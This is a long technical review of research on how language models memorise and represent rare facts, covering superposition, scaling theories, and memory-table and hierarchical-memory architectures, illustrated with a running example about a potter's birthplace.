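Studies of memorised text in language models point to different parts of the network. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that verbatim memorisation in Pythia models depends on weights throughout the network, with peaks in the lower layers and the MLPs. It also reports that information about these passages in the lower layers is unusually resistant to later training, so a passage needs few repetitions to stay memorised. The study tested only verbatim text, but if the same were true of facts, three exposures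 might be enough for Varnholt.

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) reviews other attempts to locate memorisation. Niklas Stoehr and colleagues (2024) found that memorised passages produced larger gradients in the lower layers, and linked memorisation to one attention head in those layers. Tarun Ram Menta and colleagues (2025) reduced recitation by switching off attention in the highest layers, with little effect on other abilities. Merullo and colleagues reduced it by editing MLPs in layers 23 to 25 out of 32, which they chose by trying different layers.

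These results are compatible if reciting a passage requires many parts of the network. Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts (2024) found that certain tokens in a prompt trigger important words later in the passage, while the model fills in the rest using its general language ability. Damage to the triggers, the words they lead to or that general ability would stop the recitation, so an experimenter could stop it by intervening in any of several places, even if none of them stores the passage.

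Different passages also seem to share weights. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with a method that learns which individual weights to switch off. They trained this method on about 500 memorised passages and tested it on about 500 others from the same collection. The model could then recite only 6% of the new passages exactly. If each passage had its own weights, the model should still have been able to recite most of them. It could still complete 60% of a set of famous quotations, so different kinds of text seem to rely on partly different weights. The method may also have learned to disrupt recitation in general, since the model it produced mostly wrote nonsense when given the start of a memorised passage.

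*Guess or Recall?* describes a memorised paragraph as distributed over many triggers, whereas it treats a single fact as something a model could encode at one point. The localisation experiments on facts don't establish that models encode them this way, since recall passes through several layers and can depend on many neurons. The distinction is also less clear when all the exposures to a fact use the same words. If Varnholt's three pages were copies of one biography, a model might complete the sentence about her birth with "Husum" but fail to answer a question about where she was born. Finding the weights behind that sentence would then locate a memorised passage, not a fact the model could use in other contexts.

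## Do larger models represent rare facts more distinctly?

Larger models recall more rare facts, but we can't infer from this how they represent those facts. Suppose a small model gives the wrong birthplace for the potter Ilse Varnholt, substituting another potter's, and a larger model gives the correct one, Husum. In the larger model, the direction for Varnholt might overlap less with the directions for other people. The larger model might also represent more about her, such as her craft and her region, while the smaller one represents only that she is German. Or both models might have learned the link to Husum from the same web page, and only the larger one kept it while training on other text.

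Any of these changes would make the fact more distinct without requiring a dedicated unit. Most of the evidence about them is indirect, because it comes from studying tokens, artificial rules or whole relations rather than single facts that a model saw only a few times in training.

### Knowledge in equal-sized pieces

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an early account of why size helps, treats knowledge as a list of separate pieces called quanta. A quantum might be the ability to retrieve a fact, run an algorithm or do something else, and a model has either learned it or not. Models learn the most frequently used quanta first. If each quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *C*, a model with *N* parameters learns about *N*/*C* of them.

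The theory also assumes that the quantum at rank *k* helps with a share of the text proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1). The part of the loss that a larger model could still remove then shrinks as *N*^(−α). Michaud and colleagues measured α as about 0.083 in six Pythia models. With that value, a model ten times larger learns ten times as many quanta, and its rarest quantum is about 12 times less common than the smaller model's.

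One test of the theory used 500 artificial tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task asked whether a particular set of three bits contained an odd number of ones. Wider networks solved more tasks, roughly from most to least frequent. Each task went from unsolved to solved at a particular scale, but the average loss across tasks fell smoothly.

The pattern was less clear in language models. The loss on a few tokens in ordinary text dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens improved at several sizes. If the theory is right, most predictions depend on several quanta. Predicting "Husum" might depend on what the model has learned about German towns and about potters, as well as anything specific to Varnholt. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) also assumes that models learn in discrete pieces. It finds that the quantisation model accurately predicts the benefit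 of more parameters but usually underestimates the benefit of longer training.

Requiring a fixed number of parameters per quantum limits the model to *N*/*C* quanta, but the theory doesn't require each quantum to have its own block of parameters. The associative memories described earlier can also store only a limited number of facts, even though every fact uses every weight.

### Less overlap between directions

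In the quantisation model, a small language model lacks rare knowledge altogether. A small model could instead represent everything, but with so much overlap that it confuses one thing with another. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) compared these possibilities in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, using a toy network much like the one Elhage and colleagues built. The network has *m* dimensions and must represent many more concepts than that. Each concept has a vector whose length shows how strongly the network represents it. A length near 0 means that the network ignores the concept.

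A change to the training method determined the outcome. When training steadily shrank the vectors, the network represented roughly the *m* most common concepts, with little overlap, and ignored the rest, which is called weak superposition. The error in this case comes from the ignored concepts, so the benefit of a wider network depends on how common the next few concepts are.

When training instead pushed every vector towards a length of 1, the network represented all the concepts and let them overlap, which is strong superposition. Its error comes mainly from the overlaps, and geometry limits how small those can be. With *ν* vectors of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

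√((*ν* − *m*) / (*m*(*ν* − 1)))

For the three arrows in a plane described earlier, *ν* is 3 and *m* is 2, so the limit is ½, which is exactly their overlap. When there are far more vectors than dimensions, the limit is close to 1/√*m*. The squared overlap is then about 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves it. The loss in the toy networks also fell roughly as 1/*m* across a wide range of frequency distributions.

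Even under strong superposition, the network generally represented common concepts more distinctly than rare ones. In a network with *m* dimensions, about *m*²/2 of the concepts, mostly the more common ones, had vectors longer than 1 that overlapped about as little as geometry allows. The rest, mostly rarer, had shorter vectors that overlapped more. With 1,000 concepts, the first group would grow from about 200 concepts at 20 dimensions to about 800 at 40. In the toy model, a wider network therefore represents many of the rarer concepts more distinctly.

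Liu and colleagues looked for the same pattern in four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a concept and represented it by its row in the matrix that turns the final residual stream into token scores. After they scaled the rows to the same length, the average squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/*m*, where *m* is the model's width. The part of the loss that depended on width fell as 1/*m*^0.91, close to the toy model's prediction.

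This is good evidence that wider models separate their tokens better, but weak evidence about rare tokens, because the measurement averages over all pairs and doesn't show whether rare tokens benefit more than common ones. Randomly chosen vectors also have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so the pattern could arise without training giving the tokens any special arrangement.

Tokens are also far fewer than facts. Qwen2.5-7B has a width of 3,584, which makes *m*²/2 about 6.4 million. That is more than its vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, but far less than the 300 million facts such a model might hold. If every fact had its own direction in the residual stream, the toy model would predict that most of them, including Varnholt's birthplace, are in the more crowded group. However, a model can link a person's vector to a town's without giving the link its own direction in the residual stream.

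A wider model can also capture a rare item better without representing it completely. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analyse a simple model that predicts each token from the one before it. Every token has a fixed random vector of *N* numbers, and training adjusts only the weights that read those vectors. If a token makes up a share *p* of the text, the best model of this kind captures about

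*p* / (*p* + *ν*)

of what usually follows it. Here *ν* is not a number of vectors but whatever value makes these fractions add up to *N* across all the tokens. A wider model has a smaller *ν*. The two values of *ν* below are invented.

| Token's share of the text | Captured when *ν* = 0.001 | Captured when *ν* = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 50% |

The rare token gains much more than the common one, although neither has a dimension to itself. More training text can't make up for a lack of width in this model. Enoch and Dohmatob found that their predictions closely matched experiments on two collections of real text, but those experiments also tested tokens rather than facts.

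### Which features a small model leaves out

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) study what happens when several tasks compete for the same neurons. In their toy network, 32 tasks share one hidden layer but have separate output weights. Each task requires the network to reproduce certain features of the input, some of which matter more than others. Features from different tasks are at right angles to each other.

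Huang and colleagues prove that the best network with *N* neurons keeps the *N* features with the highest utility:

utility = frequency of the task × strength of the feature

Suppose there are two tasks. The common one makes up 95% of the examples and the rare one 5%. Both have features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The features with the highest utility are:

| Rank | Feature | Utility |
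|---|---|---|
| 1 | Common task, first feature | 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 |
| 2 | Common task, second | 0.95 × 1/4 = 0.238 |
| 3 | Common task, third | 0.95 × 1/9 = 0.106 |
| 4 | Common task, fourth | 0.95 × 1/16 = 0.059 |
| 5 | Rare task, first | 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 |
| 6 | Common task, fifth | 0.95 × 1/25 = 0.038 |

A network of width 4 keeps no feature of the rare task, however long it trains, because a fourth feature of the common task has a higher utility. A network of width 5 keeps the rare task's first feature, which alone removes 61% of the error on that task. The second feature has a utility of only 0.0125 and ranks tenth, so the network needs a width of 10 to keep it. Together, the two features remove 76% of the error. A larger network can therefore represent more features of a rare item, as well as a larger number of rare items.

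The rule depends on a feature's strength as well as its task's frequency. If the rare task's first feature had a strength of 2, its utility would be 0.1, and even the network of width 4 would keep it. When Huang and colleagues varied how the tasks' strengths were distributed, their networks sometimes learned a feature of a rarer task before one of a more common task, as the rule predicts. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 didn't help narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed.

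The sharp cut-off between widths 4 and 5 probably doesn't apply to language models. This toy network either keeps a feature or drops it, as in weak superposition, whereas Liu and colleagues found that token representations in language models overlap. The order in which features get space could still be similar.

### Learning a rare item and losing it again

A small network does learn something from each rare example, but it loses what it learned before the next one arrives. Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a single neuron and two tasks. The neuron's direction makes an angle *θ* with the common task's feature, so it serves only the common task at 0 degrees and only the rare one at 90. A rare example increases the angle, and every common example reduces it. If the angle is *θ*₀ after a rare example, then after *G* common examples it is about

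*θ*₀e^(−2*ηG*)

where *η* is the learning rate. This approximation applies when the angle is small. With *η* = 0.01, the neuron keeps 82% of the change after ten common examples, 14% after a hundred and practically nothing after a thousand.

Extra neurons help because training on a common task changes the weights only to the extent that the network still gets that task wrong. Once a wide network has learned the common tasks well, their updates become small and interfere little with anything else it has learned.

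Whether a rare feature survives in the long run depends on the utility of the weakest common feature competing with it. In the example above, that utility is 0.059 in the network of width 4. This exceeds the rare feature's 0.05, so training on the common task eventually pushes the rare feature out. In the network of width 5, the weakest competing feature has a utility of only 0.038, so the rare feature stays.

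To test retention separately from frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld the rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time, then presented all the missed examples in one batch, so the total number of rare examples stayed the same. In narrow networks, the signal for the rare task rose after each of these batches and then fell back almost to zero. Wide networks retained enough of the signal for the next batch to build on. Longer gaps reduced how much of the rare task a network had learned by the end of training, and this effect was much larger in narrow networks than in wide ones.

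This may explain the learnability threshold that Chang and colleagues proposed for facts. If Varnholt's three pages are far apart in training, a small model may learn about her from scratch each time, while a larger one still retains some of what it learned from the previous page.

### Rare rules in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text, into which they inserted examples of two artificial rules. They chose 100 tokens at random and gave each one a hidden number from 0 to 99. In the comparison rule, two of these tokens were followed by a third that indicated whether the first number was smaller than the second. In the addition rule, the third token was the one whose number matched the last two digits of the other two numbers' sum.

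Each rule covered 10,000 pairs of tokens, half of which were kept for testing. The rules ranged in frequency from about 1,000 examples per training batch to one example every ten batches.

Larger models learned the rules at lower frequencies than smaller ones. They also gave the right answers for pairs they had never seen, so they hadn't just memorised the examples. For addition, only the larger models did this, and only when the examples were relatively frequent.

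Another result suggests that size matters especially for rare items. With ten to a hundred comparison examples per batch, models that predicted ordinary text equally well were also about equally good at the rule, whatever their size. With only one example per batch, larger models did better than smaller ones that predicted ordinary text equally well, and the smaller ones stopped improving one after another. The gap between examples also mattered, since inserting 100 examples every 100 batches worked less well than inserting one in every batch, although the total was the same.

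To find out how the models represented the comparison rule, Huang and colleagues searched the residual stream for a direction that encoded the order of the 100 tokens, and found one in the first layer. When they replaced a token's position along this direction with another token's, the model's answer changed to match the new order 96% of the time. For addition, they looked for wave-like features that let a model add numbers as if moving around a circle. These features developed faster in larger models and when examples were more frequent.

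However, they didn't compare model sizes at the lowest frequencies. For the comparison task, they used about ten examples per batch, a frequency at which size made little difference to models of equal general ability. For the addition task, they used the highest frequency they tested. They varied frequency only in the 1-billion-parameter model. The results therefore show that size and frequency each help a model represent a rule, but not how size affects the representation of a very rare rule.

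The last test used gradients to measure interference directly. Huang and colleagues selected the neurons in the first MLP layer that mattered most for learning the comparison rule. They then used cosine similarity to compare the change to those neurons that would improve performance on the rule fastest with the changes that ordinary text produced. Cosine similarity is 1 for changes in the same direction, 0 for unrelated changes and −1 for opposite ones.

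The similarity averaged 0.10 (±0.09 between batches) in the 20-million-parameter model and less than 0.0001 (±0.02) in the 1-billion-parameter model. Ordinary text therefore hardly affected what the larger model had learned about the rule. The larger model's test loss on the rule also fell further when training included examples of it every 100 batches.

Geometry may explain part of this difference. A neuron's vectors have 192 entries in the smaller model and 2,048 in the larger one, and unrelated vectors tend to be closer to right angles when they have more entries. A larger model could therefore have less interference without reserving any neurons for the rule. Taken literally, the positive average in the smaller model means that ordinary text tended to help with the rule, so any damage from ordinary text must have come from the large swings between batches.

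The most important limitation for rare facts is that the models were learning rules. Every example of the comparison rule helps a model work out the same order of 100 tokens, which then gives the answer for thousands of other pairs. But a model can't work out that Varnholt was born in Husum from any number of other people's birthplaces.

The rules also appeared much more often than her birthplace. One example every ten batches comes to about 5,000 examples in a full run of 50,000 batches. Each example contains two of the 100 tokens, so each token appears about 100 times. Each token's hidden number is arbitrary, so learning it is somewhat like memorising a fact, but with about 100 exposures instead of three. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that rarer tasks, larger models or much longer training might give different results.

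Other text doesn't always compete with rare items, and can help a model learn them. In *LongTail-Swap*, Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues (2025) tested whether models with about 150 million parameters, trained on either 10 million or 100 million words, could tell correct uses of rare words from incorrect ones, such as a sentence about a boat sleeping on a mat. On words that had appeared the same number of times in training, models trained on the larger collection did better, even though each word made up a tenth as much of the text. The models probably learned more from the extra text about how words are used in general. That would help a model use an unfamiliar noun correctly, but it wouldn't supply an arbitrary fact such as Varnholt's birthplace.

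### How often a relation must appear to become linear

The closest of these studies to a comparison of real facts across model sizes is by Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. (This is a separate study from the one on curvature.) They asked when a model's recall of a relation, such as a person's mother or a country's capital, behaves like a simple linear map:

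vector for the answer ≈ *W* × (vector for the subject) + *b*

The subject's vector comes from a middle layer, and the model predicts the next token from the answer's vector. A single matrix *W* and vector *b* must map one to the other for every subject in the relation. Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples, then used the map to edit the vectors of other subjects. For birthplace, they would change Dante's vector so that the map gave Prague instead of Florence, then check whether the model then answered Prague. The proportion of successful edits is the relation's causality score.

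They studied 24 relations in three models and counted how often each subject appeared near its answer in the training text. The more often the pairs in a relation appeared together, the higher its causality score tended to be (*r* = 0.82). Above a certain average count, the score was consistently above 0.9:

| Model | Parameters | Average number of times a subject and its answer appear together |
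|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 1 billion | About 4,000 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | About 2,000 |
| OLMo-7B | 7 billion | About 1,000 |

In the OLMo models, the same threshold applied throughout training. A relation that had reached it after 41 billion tokens very likely already had a reliable linear map, so the number of exposures mattered more than how far training had progressed.

The larger OLMo model needed about a quarter as many exposures as the smaller one. This fits the idea that larger models represent less common facts more distinctly, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to draw conclusions about the effect of size. GPT-J also had different training data.

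These thresholds are averages for whole relations and are hundreds of times higher than Varnholt's three exposures. A relation with an average of 1,000 can still include many rare facts, because a few very common ones can raise the average. The model might then use the same map for Varnholt's birthplace as for Dante's, even though almost no text mentions Varnholt's. Merullo and colleagues also tried to use how well the linear map worked to predict how often a particular subject and answer had appeared together. The predictions were hardly better than guessing the average, so the measure seems to reveal little about how common any single fact is.

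A model can also recall rare facts without a good linear map. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together in the training text only about 21 times on average. The causality score for this relation was 44%. Merullo and colleagues found one other relation, between products and companies, that had accuracy far above its causality score, and it was also uncommon in the training text.

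This is the strongest hint here that models may recall rare facts differently. OLMo-7B may store each star's constellation more individually, or it could use a more complicated calculation that all the stars share and that a linear map can't capture. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts.

### Better separation, or a unit for each fact?

A good linear map is evidence that the facts in a relation share a computation, because the same *W* and *b* apply to every subject. If a larger model can apply the map reliably after fewer exposures, it distinguishes the subjects and answers better, but it hasn't given each fact its own unit.

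Adding a fifth neuron to the toy network of Huang and colleagues lets it keep the rare task's first feature, but this doesn't show that the fifth neuron is reserved for the rare task. The theory determines only which directions the five neurons cover together, and this hidden layer, like the residual stream, has no natural axes. The rare feature would have its own direction, but all five neurons could help represent it.

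Huang and colleagues give one example in which neurons specialise. They trained a network on two tasks, one making up 90% of the examples and the other 10%, with a gate that determined how much each neuron contributed. A network with one neuron learned the common task, but when there were two, each specialised in a different task. This shows that training can give a rare task its own neuron when there are as many neurons as tasks. A language model may hold hundreds of facts for every MLP neuron, so it can't give most of them their own neuron.

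In the OLMo models, the direction that encoded the order of the 100 tokens served thousands of pairs, so it was a unit for the rule rather than for any one pair. The neurons in the gradient test came closer to being dedicated units, but they were selected because the rule strongly affected their gradients. This doesn't show whether they also had other functions, as the test of exclusivity requires.

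These studies support the view that larger models separate and retain what they learn better, not that they dedicate a unit to each rare fact. One could test facts directly by replacing the rules in Huang and colleagues' experiment with invented birthplaces, showing each a few times, and training models of several sizes on the same text. Ablating the neurons involved in recalling one person's birthplace could then show whether they also affect recall of other people's. If larger models only separate facts better, the same neurons should still help recall many people's birthplaces, but ablating them should cause fewer errors than in smaller models.

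## What happens when rare facts are given separate parameters by design?

In ordinary training, every document can change the same weights. Designers can instead build models in which some parameters change only when the text concerns a certain topic, contains a certain phrase or comes from a certain document. If sharing weights makes rare facts hard to keep, separate parameters should help with rare facts more than with common ones. Because the designers impose the separation, such a result would show that separation can help, but not that ordinary models separate their facts.

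*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2026) reviews some earlier attempts. Berges and colleagues (2024) raised scores on factual benchmarks by adding memory layers, which store many keys and values but use only a few for each token. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi and colleagues, 2024) found that adding experts to mixture-of-experts models improved memorisation, but reasoning stopped improving if the number of parameters used per token stayed the same. However, *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) cites studies in which experts mostly specialised in simple features of syntax and partly duplicated one another.

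### Parameters fetched by topic

Pouransari and colleagues, at Apple, separated parameters by topic:

1. An existing model turned each of 3.2 billion web documents into a list of 384 numbers, so that documents on similar subjects had similar lists.
2. A clustering program divided the documents into 16 groups, divided each group into 16 smaller ones, and repeated this until there were four levels.
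3. Each group received its own block of parameters, in the form of extra MLP neurons.
4. For each document or question, the model fetches the blocks for the groups it belongs to, one per level, and uses them alongside an "anchor" model that handles all text.

Their largest anchor had 1.4 billion parameters and used blocks from the first three levels only.

| Level | Number of groups | Average documents per group | Extra neurons per layer in the 1.4-billion model |
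|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 200 million | 768 |
| 2 | 256 | 12.5 million | 256 |
| 3 | 4,096 | 780,000 | 16 |
| 4 | 65,536 | 49,000 | None |

Even at the fourth level, a block would store facts about a topic rather than a single fact. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, a level-3 block has 384 neurons across 24 layers, with about 2.4 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter and 50 bits per fact, it could hold about 94,000 facts.

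Every document updates the anchor, but on average only one in 4,096 updates a given level-3 block. If a million documents came between two pages about Ilse Varnholt, only about 244 would change her block. Pouransari and colleagues argue that this protects rare facts from updates that would otherwise erase them, and that the remaining updates do less harm because they come from similar text. The second claim is doubtful for arbitrary facts. Pages about other North Frisian potters might teach the model about the region and the craft, but in the associative memories described earlier, birthplaces interfered most between similar people.

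To test rare knowledge, the researchers asked the models for the atomic numbers of all 118 chemical elements and sorted the elements into five groups by how often their names appeared in the training data. On the rarest group, which had about 24 elements, the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 17% (roughly 4 correct answers), and the model with fetched parameter blocks scored 83% (roughly 20). The fetched blocks added only about 10% to the parameters in use.

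These facts are probably much less rare than Varnholt's birthplace, since every periodic table lists even the most obscure elements. The count is also of mentions of the element's name, not of documents that give its atomic number. The model with blocks had also trained on twice as much text as the ordinary one.

Pouransari and colleagues blocked the best-matching sixteenth of the memory bank, the full collection of blocks from which a 410-million-parameter model fetches parameters. Accuracy on all the elements fell from 70% to 20%. That sixteenth contained about 800 million parameters, so the test shows that a large region was necessary, but not that any small unit was.

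They also gave the 1.4-billion model the wrong blocks for a question about fermium's atomic number, which is 100. The model still answered 100 when the blocks at levels 2 and 3 were wrong. When the level-1 block was wrong too, it answered 92, which is uranium's number. The answer therefore depended on a block that served about 200 million documents, rather than on the most specialised one. When asked for the leopard's scientific name, the model answered "the lion" once the level-2 block was wrong, so that fact needed a more specific block.

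The position of the extra neurons also mattered. Pouransari and colleagues added blocks to a finished 160-million-parameter model with 35 layers, which got 1.7% of the atomic numbers right. Adding blocks in the last ten layers raised this to 20.3%, while adding them in ten middle layers left it at 1.7%. Causal tracing had suggested that facts are stored in the middle layers, but, as with editing, the best place to add a fact isn't necessarily where ordinary training would have stored it.

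### Separation or extra capacity?

A model with fetched blocks has more parameters than the same model without them, so it may score better even if storing facts separately doesn't help. To check this, Pouransari and colleagues trained a "generic" block, equal in size to the blocks fetched for one question, and used it for every question. They compared average scores on seven benchmarks that require specific knowledge, such as TriviaQA and school science questions.

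| Anchor | No extra block | Generic block | Blocks fetched by topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million parameters | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410 million | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4 billion | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Most of the gain therefore depended on fetching blocks by topic. Longer training doesn't explain the gain either, because an ordinary 410-million-parameter model trained on as much text as the one with blocks scored only 41.1%. On six benchmarks that depend more on language and common knowledge, fetched blocks were at most 0.8 points better than the generic block. So the benefit was greatest for specific knowledge. However, these benchmarks don't measure how rare each fact is, and Pouransari and colleagues didn't report the generic block's score on the rare elements.

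The benefit depended on what the blocks contained. In another test, fetching a single block from the 65,536 at the finest level raised a 160-million-parameter model's score on easy science questions from 55.5% to 60.9%. When Pouransari and colleagues averaged the results over that block and its 15 nearest relatives in the hierarchy, the score was 55.8%, so blocks for neighbouring topics were almost no help.

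But the generic block is only as large as the blocks fetched for one question. For the 160-million-parameter anchor model, that is 18 million parameters, while the full bank contains 4.6 billion. The fetched blocks might do better simply because the bank can hold more facts.

It's hard to separate the two explanations, because splitting a bank of fixed size into more blocks makes each block smaller, which leaves fewer parameters for each question. When Pouransari and colleagues arranged the 4.6 billion parameters as 16 large blocks, the 160-million-parameter model scored 43.2%, compared with 37.8% when they arranged them mostly as thousands of small blocks. In these tests, having more parameters for each question outweighed any benefit from finer separation.

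A fairer control would be an ordinary model with as many parameters as the anchor and the whole bank combined. Pouransari and colleagues didn't train one, but their results suggest that it would do better. The 160-million-parameter model with its 4.6-billion-parameter bank scored 40.3%, slightly less than an ordinary 410-million-parameter model, despite training on twice as much text. On these benchmarks, adding billions of separate parameters helped about as much as adding 250 million shared ones. The separate parameters do have an advantage, since most of them can stay in slower, cheaper storage until they're needed to answer a question.

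The atomic numbers do not require separate storage either. Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model, gave the right number for 96.6% of the elements, and adding fetched blocks made no difference. The blocks greatly helped much smaller models, raising Gemma 3 270M's accuracy from 1.7% to 49.2%. Separate storage may therefore compensate for a lack of size or training.

### A lookup table for short phrases

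Engram, a design from the Chinese company DeepSeek, separates parameters by the exact words in the text instead of by topic. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of large tables whose rows are vectors learned in training. At each token, the model looks up two sequences, the last two tokens and the last three, using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns a sequence into a row number. The tables are too small to give every possible sequence its own row, so unrelated sequences sometimes share one. To limit the resulting confusion, the model looks up each sequence in eight tables with different hash functions.

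The model then compares what it has retrieved with the rest of the text. From the retrieved rows, it computes a key *k* and a value *v*, and it compares *k* with the current residual stream vector *h*:

gate = σ(*h*·*k* / √*d*)

addition to the residual stream = gate × *v*

Here *d* is the number of entries in each vector, and the model rescales *h* and *k* before comparing them. If the retrieved rows don't fit the context, the gate is close to zero and they have little effect.

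If the tokeniser splits Varnholt's surname into "Var", "n" and "holt", the model can retrieve rows for the whole surname when it reaches the last piece. But the lookup covers only those three tokens and leaves out "Ilse", so everyone named Varnholt gets the same rows. At the end of "Ilse Varnholt was born in", the model retrieves the rows for "born in" and "was born in", which are the same whoever the sentence is about. A row can therefore supply information about a name, much like the entity neurons in Qwen, but other parts of the network still have to select the birthplace.

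Cheng and colleagues compared separate and ordinary parameters while holding the total fixed, which the Apple study did not do. They replaced some of the experts in mixture-of-experts models with Engram tables, and also kept the computation per token the same. Predictions were best when the tables received about 20% to 25% of the parameters that the model doesn't use for a given token. They got worse again with much larger tables and fewer experts.

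They then trained 27-billion-parameter models with and without Engram, and a larger Engram model with more table rows, on the same 262 billion tokens.

| Test | 72 experts, no tables | 55 experts, 5.7 billion table parameters | 55 experts, 18.5 billion table parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 26.7 billion | 26.7 billion | 39.5 billion |
| PopQA (facts about entities, many of them obscure) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
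| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |

With the number of parameters held fixed, PopQA scores improved by only 0.2 points, while reasoning scores improved by 5. If shared storage had hurt rare facts the most, PopQA should have improved the most. PopQA scores rose more when the tables grew, which also made the whole model larger. Rare facts in this experiment seem to have benefited more from added capacity than from separate storage.

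The result has limits. Both models were trained on little text by current standards, so most PopQA facts may have appeared too few times in training for storage to matter. The comparison model also divided its parameters among experts. Finally, Engram separates short sequences of tokens rather than facts.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the gains in reasoning to the tables, which reduce the work the layers have to do. An ordinary model may need about six layers to combine the tokens in "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person, whereas Engram does part of this with a lookup. The activations in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without it, so the Engram model would have more layers left for other processing.

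When its tables were switched off, the trained Engram model kept only 29% of its TriviaQA score but 81% to 93% of its scores on reading comprehension. Yet the model trained without tables answered almost as many TriviaQA questions as the intact Engram model. The Engram model had apparently come to rely on its tables for facts that it could otherwise have stored in the experts. Switching off a component after training therefore shows what the model depends on, but not whether it could have learned the same facts without that component.

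### What released models keep in their tables

DeepSeek has since used Engram in a released model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar table. *Let the Gate Decide* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tables make up 40% of the DeepSeek model's stored size. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) disabled the tables in both models and in LongCat-Flash-Lite by making every lookup return zero.

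| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 44.2 → 20.9 | 36.3 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 11.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4 → 95.8 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 90.8 → 13.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 97.6 → 90.2 | 95.7 → 94.5 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

Removing the tables from the DeepSeek model cut its PopQA score by more than half but hardly affected its performance in mathematics. LongCat lost nearly all its ability in mathematics and programming when its tables were removed, so such tables don't necessarily specialise in facts. Using a different test procedure, Chen and colleagues found a larger drop for DeepSeek on PopQA, from 52.4% to 15.6%. On TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts, its score fell only from 82.8% to 68.4%.

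Chen and colleagues also did milder damage to the tables by compressing each number to about one bit. They sorted the PopQA questions by how many people view the subject's Wikipedia page. The DeepSeek model lost 6.2 points on the least-viewed quarter of subjects and 1.5 on the most-viewed. Qwen's losses were less regular, at 3.0 points on the least-viewed quarter, 3.7 on the next and 0.7 on the most-viewed. Facts about obscure entities may depend more on the tables, or, as in the earlier ablations, they may just be weaker.

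The gate values support the first explanation, at least in part. For the question "Who is the author of *The Pianoplayers*?", the gate was 0.035 at the word "The" but between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The model correctly named Anthony Burgess with the original tables but named Ellen Gilchrist with the compressed ones.

To see whether this was typical, Chen and colleagues estimated how much an error in each retrieved row would affect the model's activations, and counted how often each row was used in a separate sample of 115 million tokens. For two-token sequences in the earlier of the model's two Engram layers, rows used more than 1,000 times in that sample accounted for 32% of the lookups in PopQA questions but only 3.8% of the estimated effect. Rows never used in the sample accounted for 14% of the lookups and 23% of the effect. The separate parameters in this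 released model therefore affect it most when it reads rare sequences, which often come from the names of obscure entities.

Those parameters are still not dedicated units, because different pairs of tokens can share a row. The DeepSeek model has about 16 million rows in each table and a simplified vocabulary of about 99,000 tokens. There are nearly 10 billion possible pairs of tokens, or about 600 for every row, although most of these pairs never occur in real text. The eight tables use different hash functions, so each pair has its own combination of rows even if every row in it is shared.

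Some later designs share more parameters between sequences and work at least as well. Chen and colleagues describe a version by Wuyang Zhou and colleagues (2026) in which sequences of different lengths share parts of their vectors. It predicted text as well as Engram with 20% to 27% fewer memory parameters. Tao Lin (2026) instead gave the most frequent sequences their own rows, which didn't improve results with the same number of parameters. Lin used a small model and didn't try this for rare sequences, so exclusive rows might still help those.

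### Neurons reserved for repeated text

Ghosal and colleagues tried to give individual documents separate parameters, which is closer to one unit per item. They wanted to delete memorised passages without harming the rest of the model, so they studied text repeated many times in training rather than rare facts.

They first tested whether ordinary training already keeps memorised text apart. They trained a small model on 20,000 short stories once each and another 100 stories 128 times each. In a second version, they repeated strings of random tokens instead of stories. Removing the neurons most involved in reciting the random strings did relatively little harm to the model's general ability. Removing the equivalent neurons for the repeated stories did more harm and erased the stories less effectively. The model had evidently stored the stories partly in neurons that it also used for ordinary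 language.

Varnholt's birthplace falls between these cases because it is an arbitrary fact in an ordinary sentence. The experiment is therefore evidence against automatic separation of natural text, but it does not show how a model stores the arbitrary part of a sentence.

A simple attempt to force separation failed. Ghosal and colleagues let repeated stories update only one set of neurons and all other text update only the rest. The model learned more slowly because most of its neurons could no longer learn general patterns from the repeated stories. Removing the reserved neurons also worsened its predictions on new text, since the other neurons had adapted to them during training.

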